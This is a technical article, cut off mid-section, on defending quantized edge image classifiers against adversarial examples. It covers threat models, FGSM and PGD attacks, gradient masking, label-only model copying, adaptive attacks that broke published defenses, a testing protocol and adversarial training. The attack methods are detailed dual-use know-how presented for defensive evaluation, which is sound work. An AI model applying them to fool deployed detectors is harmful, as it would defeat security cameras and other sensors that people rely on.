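# Hardening edge AI models against adversarial inputs with adversarial training, certified defenses, feature squeezing and input randomization

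## Adversarial inputs and the limits of edge hardware

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the textbook case, a faint pattern added to a photograph changes an image classifier's answer, but a person looking at the photograph notices nothing. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech recognition, malware detection and text, but most measurements concern image classifiers.

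An edge device is hardware that runs a model where the data is collected, such as a doorbell camera, a parking sensor, a phone or a robot's onboard computer. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) points out that running the model there keeps private data off the network and makes response times predictable. But the model has to be small, and it is usually quantized as well, meaning that it stores and computes its numbers as low-bit integers. Hardening such a model means making it harder to fool without exceeding what the device's hardware can handle.

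Attackers can print adversarial patterns and use them in the physical world. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes research demonstrations in which eyeglass frames misled face recognition and black and white stickers defeated a road-sign classifier. The attackers researchers have caught tend to use cruder methods, so the capable attacker described in the field's mathematics is probably not typical. NIST reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

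### Measuring a small change

Take an input x with correct label y, and a classifier f that gives every class c a score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of hardened models, call a change δ a successful adversarial perturbation when

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y and δ ∈ Δ

An attack succeeds when a change δ, drawn from the set Δ of changes the attacker can make, causes the model to score a wrong class highest. Δ usually contains every δ whose size is within a perturbation budget ε, which researchers choose to be small enough that the true label should stay the same. A targeted attack must also make the model choose one particular wrong class.

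Measuring the size of an adversarial change requires a norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. L0 is the number of pixels that change. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change.

The usual budget for small color images is L∞ with ε = 8/255, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

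RobustBench's other standard budget, L2 with ε = 0.5, allows either small changes to every color value or a large change to one. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 3,072 color values. On these images, the budget allows a change of a little over 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale to every value, or 127 steps to a single value. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm and ε.

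None of these norms measures what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this, and Croce and colleagues call resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it fits L0 best and far exceeds the 8/255 limit.

### Finding the change

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of why a 3% change can be enough, using only a weighted sum. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the shift is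 about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of roughly equal size they would typically shift the sum by less than 2m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

The attack they built on this idea is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, the error score that training reduces, and θ is the model's weights. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each input value raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full ε in that direction, in one step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested it on a handwritten-digit classifier that scored 99.2%. With a large budget of ε = 0.3, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

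One big step is crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several small ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

After each step of size α, the projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 8 intensity levels and an α of 2. A red value of 120 might go to 122, then 124, then back to 122 if the gradient changes sign, but it can never exceed 128.

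PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points on each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

The number of attack steps matters. The same hardened CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 56.1% of test images under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

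### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient in both formulas requires the model's weights. An attacker who knows the weights, the architecture and everything else about the system has white-box access. NIST includes knowledge of any defense in this definition, and recommends assuming white-box access mainly to test against the worst case. For a quantized model, Costa and Pinto also include knowledge of the scaling factors that turn integers back into real numbers.

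Sources differ on what to call attackers with less than white-box access. NIST uses "black-box" for attackers who can only query the model, whether it returns confidence scores or just labels, and "gray-box" for those with partial inside knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Costa and Pinto instead use "gray-box" for attackers who receive the class probabilities and "black-box" for those who get only the final label. Their distinction suits edge devices better, because often the chip's only output is a single pin that goes high when a person is detected.

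An attacker without the model's weights can also mount a transfer attack by making adversarial examples on a different model and using them against this one.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it classifies correctly under every change in the set Δ. Because computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, researchers instead report the share classified correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget. A better attack might have caused more errors, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

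Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out every harmful change within the budget. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack breaks 350 of those, and a proof covers 300 of the remaining 500. The true robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%.

Making a model robust normally lowers its clean accuracy. The hardened CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) reach 82–94% clean accuracy and 27–64% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that RobustBench also uses. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but their model is far too big for most edge devices. A smaller version needs 21.85 billion operations per image, and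 the convolutional network it outperformed needs 38.81 billion.

### The devices

A microcontroller puts a processor and its memory on one cheap chip. According to Costa and Pinto, common microcontrollers have a single core, flash memory and a small amount of fast working memory (SRAM), and cannot run a Unix-like operating system. Newer ones may add a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit built for the multiplications in a neural network. STMicroelectronics' *STM32N647A0* product page lists 4.2 MB of SRAM and an NPU that performs 600 billion operations a second. According to Dataweek (2025), that is 600 times the speed of the fastest chip in the older STM32H7 family, which would therefore perform about one billion. STMicroelectronics' *The most powerful STM32 series ever made* gives an average of 3 trillion operations per second per watt, so the NPU should draw around 0.2 watts at full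 speed.

Phones are much more capable than this, with gigabytes of memory that the model shares with other software and an NPU rated at tens of trillions of operations per second. Heat limits their sustained power to a few watts. Embedded GPUs go into robots and vehicles. The figures below for NVIDIA's Orin modules come from Jetson AI Lab's *Introduction to Jetson*, and those for the larger Thor come from NVIDIA.

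| Class | Example | Memory | Peak operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | STM32H7 | about 1 MB | about 1 billion | under 1 W |
| Microcontroller with NPU | STM32N6 | 4.2 MB | 600 billion | about 0.2 W (NPU only) |
| Phone | recent high-end model | 8–16 GB, shared | tens of trillions | a few watts |
| Embedded GPU | Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 67 trillion | 7–25 W |
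| Embedded GPU | Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 275 trillion | 15–60 W |
| Embedded GPU | Jetson Thor | 128 GB | 2,070 trillion (4-bit) | 40–130 W |

These are peak rates in different number formats, so the ratios are rough, but they are good enough to show the problem. The smaller model from Wu and colleagues would not fit in memory, and even if it did, it would need about 22 seconds per picture at one billion operations a second.

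The useful unit for measuring a defense's time and energy use is the forward pass, one run of the model on one input. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) timed a small CIFAR-10 classifier on three microcontroller boards. Based on their totals, each query took about a quarter of a second on the slowest board and under 40 milliseconds on the fastest, including delivery of the image. A defense that needs ten forward passes per decision would take about two and a half seconds on the slowest board and use roughly ten times the energy.

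### Eight-bit arithmetic

Quantization replaces each real number r by an integer q, using a scale s (the size of one step) and a zero point z (the integer that stands for 0):

q = round(r/s) + z, and back again r ≈ s · (q − z)

Suppose the outputs of some layer run from −1 to 3. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, which gives 255 steps, so the scale is s = 4/255 ≈ 0.0157 and the zero point is z = −64. Dividing r = 0.5 by s gives 31.9, which rounds to 32, and adding the zero point gives q = −32. Decoding q gives 0.502. Every value between about 0.494 and 0.510 maps to the same integer, and every value above 3 maps to 127. The 8-bit weights take a quarter of the space of 32-bit floating-point weights, and the device can do nearly all its work in integer multiplications and additions.

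Images arrive already in 8 bits. With an input scale of 1/255, each pixel value maps to its own integer, so an attacker's change of 8 intensity levels enters the network intact. Rounding could remove the attack only deeper in the network.

In post-training quantization, the developer runs sample inputs through a finished model, notes the range of values in each layer, chooses s and z to fit, and rounds. This takes minutes and often reduces accuracy only slightly. Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 88.3% clean accuracy in floating point to 87.5% in 8-bit integers, and their person detector fell from 91.3% to 91.0%.

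Quantization-aware training includes rounding in the training process. Each forward pass uses rounded values, while the backward pass ignores the rounding because its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The weights then settle at values where rounding does less harm. This method needs the training data and much more computation than rounding the model after training. The choice between the two methods matters for hardening because a model made robust in floating point and rounded afterwards differs slightly from the one its developer tested.

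### Why edge models are a special case

Adversarial training can fail on small networks. Mądry and colleagues found that a low-capacity network trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every input, even though ordinary training of the same network worked. Robust classification needs a more complicated boundary between classes, and a microcontroller may not have enough memory for a network that can represent one.

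The number formats an accelerator supports also limit the choice of defense. Huckelberry and colleagues list Google's Coral Edge TPU and Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU among accelerators that run only quantized networks, although recent Hexagon versions do handle 16-bit floating point. On an accelerator without floating-point support, any floating-point step in a defense must run on a slower processor, if the device has one.

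Fixed tensor shapes are a less obvious obstacle. Tools for small devices typically set the dimensions of the arrays that pass between layers when compiling the model, so that memory can be planned in advance. A defense that resizes each image at random then needs to pad it back to a fixed size or use several compiled copies of the model. A microcontroller running a model compiled for one image at a time also has to process a hundred noisy versions of an image one after another, while a server can run them through a GPU as one batch.

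Huckelberry and colleagues note that firmware updates are difficult or impossible for many embedded systems, so the defense a product ships with has to face attacks invented years later. NIST describes a history of defenses that looked good against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones. When millions of units run the same model, an attack that works on one can also work on the others. Huckelberry and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a license plate that hides a car from parking-fee detectors.

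Finally, the attacker may have physical access to the device. Huckelberry and colleagues assume an attacker who has it only temporarily, bypasses the camera, feeds images directly into the sensor connection and watches an output pin. At the speeds they measured, 50,000 queries take between half an hour and 3.4 hours. An online service could detect and block those queries, but a doorbell in somebody's garage has no such protection. An owner who manages to read out the firmware has permanent white-box access.

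### Four defenses and where their cost falls

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. This requires more computation during training, but the model on the device stays the same size. Certified defenses prove that no input change within the allowed size can alter an answer. Those based on interval bounds need special training and a calculation before the product ships, while randomized smoothing needs many forward passes at every inference. Feature squeezing coarsens the input, for instance by keeping fewer color levels. It adds a little computation to every inference when used as a filter, and at least one extra forward pass when used as a detector. Input randomization changes each input at random before the model runs, which also adds computation to every inference, and it needs further forward passes if the device averages over several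 draws.

The evidence for these defenses is uneven. NIST names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the mitigations that have held up. RobustBench excludes classifiers that use randomness or quantize their inputs, because standard attacks tend to fail on them whether or not they are robust. Feature squeezing and input randomization therefore have no comparable public ranking, so anyone who wants to use them on a device has to do much of the testing themselves.

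## Setting the threat model and testing the undefended quantized model

A threat model describes the attacker a system has to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The developer should write it down before running any test, because nobody can disprove a claim of robustness that doesn't specify the attacker.

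An attacker's goals depend on the product. Someone attacking a doorbell that detects people probably wants to pass undetected, and has little to gain from making it report a person on an empty porch. The developer should therefore count missed people separately from false alarms.

It is again safest to assume that the attacker has white-box access. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a quantized model's scales and zero points are hard to replace because every unit carries the same ones and many products never get a firmware update.

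Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, distinguish between knowing a model's architecture and knowing its implementation on the chip. Many products use a popular architecture, so an attacker may well have a related floating-point model but not the quantized one. On phones, even the quantized model is hard to hide. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) describes a tool that converts most models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for small devices, into a form that supports ordinary gradient attacks.

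Capabilities cover the kind of change the attacker can make and how large it may be. Three kinds matter for cameras, and each needs its own budget:

| Kind of change | Budget to write down | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Small noise | Norm and ε, such as L∞ with 8/255 | Someone who controls the image data |
| Patch | Share of the image it covers, and whether the attacker chooses the position | Someone who controls the image data or can put up a sticker |
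| Physical object | Size of the object, and the distances, angles and lighting in which it has to work | Anyone who can stand in front of the camera |

A patch may use any colors, so the threat model limits its area. On a 96 by 96 image, a patch of 14 by 14 pixels covers about 2%. A physical object has to work from many viewpoints, and a tester can simulate this by averaging gradients over random transformations of the image. Such an object is harder to design than noise, but Huckelberry and colleagues point out that the attacker can reuse it, whereas noise must be computed again for each image.

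It is worth testing the model against small noise even when the developer is worried only about stickers, because Carlini and colleagues expect a model that fails this test to also fail against more realistic changes.

A usable threat model for the doorbell might assume an attacker who has bought a unit, extracted the model file, and wants the detector to miss a person. They can change every color value by up to 8/255, or cover 2% of the image with a patch placed anywhere. They know about any defense, but not the random numbers it will draw. Attacks that flip bits in the stored weights are out of scope, because none of the four kinds of defense addresses them.

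### Ten attacks on three small models

Adding random noise to test images cannot replace an attack, because an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that make the system fail. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Costa and Pinto attacked three image classifiers small enough for a microcontroller. The first sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The second decides whether a 96 by 96 pixel photograph contains a person, using the Visual Wake Words dataset. Both follow MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for very small hardware. The third recognizes diseases of coffee plants, using a dataset of only 1,747 photographs. Costa and Pinto trained each model in 32-bit floating point (float-32), then rounded it to 16-bit and 8-bit integers (int-16 and int-8).

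Costa and Pinto used ten attacks. Six need gradients, among them PGD, AutoAttack and the attacks of Carlini and Wagner (C&W). The other four are query attacks, of which ZOO and Square Attack need only the class probabilities and Boundary Attack and GeoDA need only the final label. They tuned the attacks on the float model, aiming to push its accuracy below chance, and then kept those settings. They ran the four query attacks directly on the integer models. They also ran transfer attacks, using all ten attacks to generate images on the float model and then feeding those images to the integer models.

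The table gives the accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10, where the int-8 model started from 87.5%.

| Attack | Float-32, direct | Int-8, direct | Int-8, images made on float-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square-L∞ | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square-L2 | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
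| C&W-L2 | 0.0% | – | 75.7% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |
| C&W-L∞ | 0.0% | – | 5.6% |

The Square attack changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if it increases the model's error. In the Square-L∞ row, the int-8 model kept 82.3% accuracy when attacked directly, but only 29.9% on images that the same attack had made on the float model. Harmful images within the same budget therefore existed, but the direct search failed to find them. A developer who ran only the direct attack would wrongly conclude that quantization had nearly solved the problem.

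Even 29.9% greatly overstates the model's robustness. Accuracy was only 5.6% on the C&W-L∞ images, with an average change of about 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or a few intensity levels. An undefended int-8 model therefore has almost no robust accuracy, even at a budget well below the usual 8/255.

Costa and Pinto nonetheless conclude that int-8 models are generally more robust, because rounding puts images farther from the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. Their main evidence is that Boundary Attack needed an average L2 change of 1.38 on the int-8 model, against 0.19 on the float one. But their transfer results undercut this, because the int-8 model got 94% of the C&W-L∞ images wrong, and those had an average L2 change of only 0.26. So for most images the boundary was much closer than the Boundary Attack results suggest. Rounding may shift the boundary a little,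 but Boundary Attack is too inefficient to establish how far.

Rounding explains the high accuracy figures for DeepFool and C&W-L2. Both attacks search for the smallest change that fools the float model, and the average L2 change here was 0.08. Spread over 3,072 color values, that is typically about a third of one intensity level per value. Much of it disappears when the tester rounds the image to whole levels, as saving it to an 8-bit file would. The int-16 model takes finer input, and its accuracy fell much further, to 46.1% and 34.2%.

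### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish three causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Rounding has no usable derivative because its graph is a staircase, flat almost everywhere and vertical at the jumps.

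Attacks that estimate the slope from queries run into the same staircase. ZOO changes one input value by a small amount h in each direction and computes

slope ≈ (F(x + h) − F(x − h)) / 2h

Suppose F only rounds its input, in steps of 0.0157 (the scale from the earlier example of 8-bit arithmetic), and h is 0.0001. The underlying slope is 1. If x lies inside a step, both queries return the same number and the estimate is 0. If x lies at a jump, the estimate is 0.0157/0.0002, or about 78. Neither value helps the attack. In Costa and Pinto's test on CIFAR-10, ZOO did not change any pixels in the int-8 model's images. In their finite-difference gradient estimates, 70% of the entries were zero for the float model, 73% for int-16 and 88% for int-8.

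Bernhard and colleagues traced the effect to the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at 1 to 4 bits, rounding only the weights in some and both weights and activations in others. The ZOO attack reduced the accuracy of every weight-only network to 0%, the same as the float network, but a network that also had 2-bit activations kept 83%. The C&W-L2 attack, which uses an approximate gradient, cut that network's accuracy to 6%. Microcontroller models normally round both weights and activations, so a tester should expect masking.

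Saturation is another source. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the difference between the probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes and logits of 20 and 0, the probability of the correct class is about two billionths below 1, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input.

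Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, fix this by multiplying all logits by a constant β before the softmax:

p = softmax(β · a)

With β = 0.1, the logits in the example become 2 and 0, and the probability becomes 0.88. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model gives the same answers, but the gradient is usable again. They tested this on networks whose weights were all +1 or −1. Ordinary PGD at 8/255 had left 27% accuracy on one architecture and 47% on another, and twenty random restarts lowered these only to 18% and 38%. With rescaled logits, both fell to 0%.

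Bernhard and colleagues found no masking in networks with binary weights, probably because they left the input and last layers in full precision, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan, who did find masking, made every layer binary. Gupta and Ajanthan also saw no masking in ImageNet models that kept those two layers in floating point. An 8-bit model is quantized much less severely than either kind of network, but rescaling is still worth trying because it adds almost no computation to an attack. On adversarially trained networks, a fixed scaling constant (β) of 0.1 made PGD weaker than no rescaling, so Gupta and Ajanthan compute a suitable value from the network's derivatives.

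### Gradients through the rounding

The standard way around a staircase is the straight-through estimator, the trick from quantization-aware training of ignoring the rounding only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues extended it to attacks under the name Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a preprocessing step g changes its input only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker then uses

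∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), taken at u = g(x)

The attacker runs the image through g, takes the gradient of the classifier f at the result, and applies it to the original image as if g were not there. If g changes the image more drastically, the attacker replaces it with any smooth function that resembles it, but only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that also using the smooth function to compute the model's output made the attack much weaker, and in one case useless. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps.

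Costa and Pinto did not run gradient attacks directly on their integer models because the number format of TensorFlow Lite Micro, the software that runs such models on microcontrollers, rules out an exact gradient. But an attacker doesn't need an exact one. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) built a simulated int-8 model, which rounds every number as the device would but stores the results in floating point, and attacked it with PGD. Their models use brain signals from scalp electrodes to predict which of four movements a person is imagining.

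For the main architecture, PGD cut accuracy from 57.4% to 22.8% in floating point and 22.6% in simulated int-8. Examples made on the floating-point model were almost as effective against the int-8 model, cutting its accuracy to 22.8%. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 made no difference in a pilot run, and none of these results suggests gradient masking. Rehman and Shafique then replayed inputs on a Jetson Orin Nano, and its predictions matched the simulation's in 95–98% of cases. This is weaker evidence for integer-only microcontrollers, because the Jetson ran some layers in floating point, and for image models, because the inputs were brain signals. It is still the best available support for trusting the results of attacks on a simulation.

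The two studies disagree about how rounding affects gradients. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Rehman and Shafique measured at least 0.996 between float and int-8. Costa and Pinto, who first converted their integer models back to floating point, report 0.99 for the coffee model but 0.00 for the other two. The zeros are hard to reconcile with their own transfer results, because AutoAttack relies heavily on gradients and the CIFAR-10 images it made on the float model fooled the int-8 version 90% of the time. A tester who gets such a zero should suspect the conversion before attributing the result to the model.

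### Attacking through a copy

An attacker who has no access to a model's weights and sees only its final label can train a copy of it. Huckelberry and colleagues sent 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to an int-8 classifier, recorded the label it gave each one, and trained larger networks on the image-label pairs. The copies agreed with the original on about 83% of images. The researchers then ran FGSM and PGD on the copies with ε = 8/255 to make adversarial examples from 1,000 test images, and tested these on the original. FGSM cut the original's accuracy from 85.3% to 50.0%, and PGD cut it to 38.0%. The attacker has to send the 50,000 queries only once, since every further adversarial example comes from the copy.

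They compare the 47.3-point drop with the 5.2 points that Square-L∞ achieved in Costa and Pinto's test. The new attack had about three times the L∞ budget, so the comparison overstates its advantage. It also cut the float version's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, nearly as large a drop, although they describe its effectiveness as specific to quantized hardware. The quantized model differs in that the competing query attacks do badly on it.

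The method was much less effective on person detection. FGSM caused the largest drop in accuracy, 12.7 points (from 86.1% to 73.4%), while PGD caused a drop of 10.4 points. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class model has a simpler decision boundary, which takes a larger perturbation to cross. They also note that yes-or-no answers provide less information for training the copy, and that 50,000 queries amounted to only half of the original training set.

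Costa and Pinto's results count against the first of these explanations. Their int-8 person detector fell to 2.2% under AutoAttack images made on its float version, with changes smaller than 8/255, so an attacker with a good model to work from could easily cross the boundary. The best of Huckelberry and colleagues' copies reached only 72% accuracy on a task where the original scored 85.6%. The 12.7-point figure therefore applies to an attacker who has only labels and a poor copy, and the developer should not rely on it once someone has extracted the model file.

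Two limits apply to both tasks. The attacker had images from the dataset used to train the target model, which makes the model easier to copy. Huckelberry and colleagues warn of stickers and printed clothing but tested only digital noise.

Their timings are useful for planning any test or defense. The 3.4 hours for 50,000 CIFAR-10 queries on the slowest board work out as follows:

3.4 × 3,600 s / 50,000 ≈ 0.245 s, or 245 ms per query

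The half hour on the fastest board works out to 36 ms per query. The camera attached to it delivers at most 30 frames a second, or one every 33 ms, so the camera limits the query rate and the network may well run faster. The person detector, which takes larger images, also needed half an hour on that board.

At 245 ms per inference, replaying 1,000 finished adversarial images on the board takes about four minutes. A query attack that makes 1,000 queries per image takes 68 hours. It makes sense to run the search on a workstation and use the board only for the replay.

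### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defense it targets. For an undefended quantized model, this requires little more than handling the rounding properly. Once the developer adds a defense, adaptive attacks become the most important part of the test.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to these seven broke six completely and one partially. In response, researchers began to include adaptive attacks in their evaluations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen newer defenses they tested, even though nearly all had come with such an evaluation.

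One of the thirteen defenses relied on quantization. It took a majority vote among a full-precision network, one with 2-bit activations and 4-bit weights, and one with 2 bits for both. Its developers had reported 13.5% accuracy at a very large budget of ε = 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities, ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, and reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller budget of ε = 0.031.

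Another case shows how much measured accuracy depends on the attack's settings. An ensemble of deliberately diverse networks had a reported accuracy of 48% at ε = 0.01, mostly because the attack stopped too early, after 10 steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Using 50 steps then lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack, with a few repeats, lowered it to 0%.

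Things have not improved much since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them, with adversarial training as the main empirical exception. But such attacks may soon become easier to write. Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests language models on this task, using published image defenses, and describes it as hard but feasible.

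### A test protocol

The developer needs three versions of the model: the float model before quantization, a simulated int8 model that supports straight-through gradients, and the integer file that will ship. Robust accuracy always refers to the integer file. The developer uses the other two to make adversarial examples for it.

| Version | What to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Float model | PGD, AutoAttack and C&W-L∞ | Clean and robust accuracy; the images |
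| Simulated int-8 | The same, plus PGD with rescaled logits | The same; agreement with the integer file |
| Integer file on a workstation | All images from the rows above, Square Attack, one label-only attack, random noise | Clean and robust accuracy |
| Integer file on the board | Replay of the finished images | Agreement with the workstation; time per query |

Before counting an adversarial image, the tester should round it to whole intensity levels and check that it is still within the budget. If the threat model includes patches or objects, they need a separate run with their own budget. The tester should also separately report accuracy against an attacker who can only query the device, using a copy of the model to create the attacks as Huckelberry and colleagues did, because that accuracy may be much higher and holds only while the model file stays secret.

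Carlini and colleagues advise starting attacks from at least 10 random points. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they expect a gradient attack to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. If doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy further, the attack has not converged. Query attacks may need over 100,000 queries for one image, which would take almost seven hours on the slowest board.

Any of the following suggests masked gradients or a faulty attack:

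- FGSM, with its single step, does better than PGD on the same model.
- A query attack, or images made on another model, break more images than a gradient attack on the model itself.
- Random noise within the budget fools the model on images that PGD could not break. Carlini and colleagues suggest 10,000 or more random tries per image.
- Accuracy does not fall as ε grows, or it levels off above chance. At L∞ with ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image solid gray, so no model can honestly beat guessing there.

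Passing one check is not enough. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks behaved normally as ε grew, and only the other comparisons revealed a problem. Carlini and colleagues say that even a worthless defense could pass every item on their checklist.

The main result should be a curve of accuracy against ε, such as at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255, because a single point can hide a steep drop just beyond it. At each ε, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and PGD causes errors on 600 of these, Square Attack on 550, and both on 500. At least one attack succeeds on 650 images, leaving 200, so robust accuracy is 20%. Testing with PGD alone would have given 25%. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is up to about 3 percentage points either way, so smaller differences between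 two models could be due to chance.

The developer should save the test images, attack settings and random seeds, since every defense has to beat this baseline under the same conditions. The saved adversarial examples are of limited further use because they were made to fool the undefended model, and an attacker who knows about the new defense will make others.

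## Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training sets a harder target. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ E₍x,y₎ [ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E₍x,y₎ is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the allowed change δ to one image that most increases the model's loss. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change.

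If the loss were tiny for every change in Δ, no allowed attack could fool the model on those images. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so training uses the highest loss PGD finds, which gives no guarantee. Training on proved bounds, a certified defense, restores a guarantee but makes the model considerably less accurate.

Updating the weights on attacked images might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst change to each image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, implies that these updates do lower it if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Common network layers aren't smooth everywhere, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

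### One training step and its cost

With their CIFAR-10 settings, one step on a batch of images goes as follows:

1. Attack the batch with seven 2-level steps of PGD from a random starting point. Each step takes one pass forward through the network and one backward to the pixels.
2. Run the attacked batch forward with its correct labels and backward to the weights, then update the weights.

The adversarial examples for the next batch come from attacking the updated model, so they change as the weights do. Restarting PGD from several random points is unnecessary because each image gets a new starting point every time it reappears in training.

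An attack of K steps takes K forward-backward passes, and the weight update takes one more. Ordinary training takes only the pass for the weight update, so adversarial training takes about 8 times as much computation with seven attack steps and about 11 times as much with ten. A model that normally trains in 15 minutes would take about two hours with seven steps.

Adversarial training adds no computation on the device, because the hardened network is the same size as before and still needs only one forward pass per decision.

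### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

The min-max objective offers no direct way to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting the errors in two:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. If a model classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly, but allowed changes can make it misclassify 350 of those, its natural error is 15%, its boundary error is 35%, and its robust error, the sum of the two, is 50%.

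A toy example shows why accuracy on natural inputs and robustness to attack can conflict. Inputs lie on a line, and their labels alternate in stripes of width ε, the furthest an attacker can move an input. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on natural inputs, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any input into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

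Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(f(x), f(x + δ))

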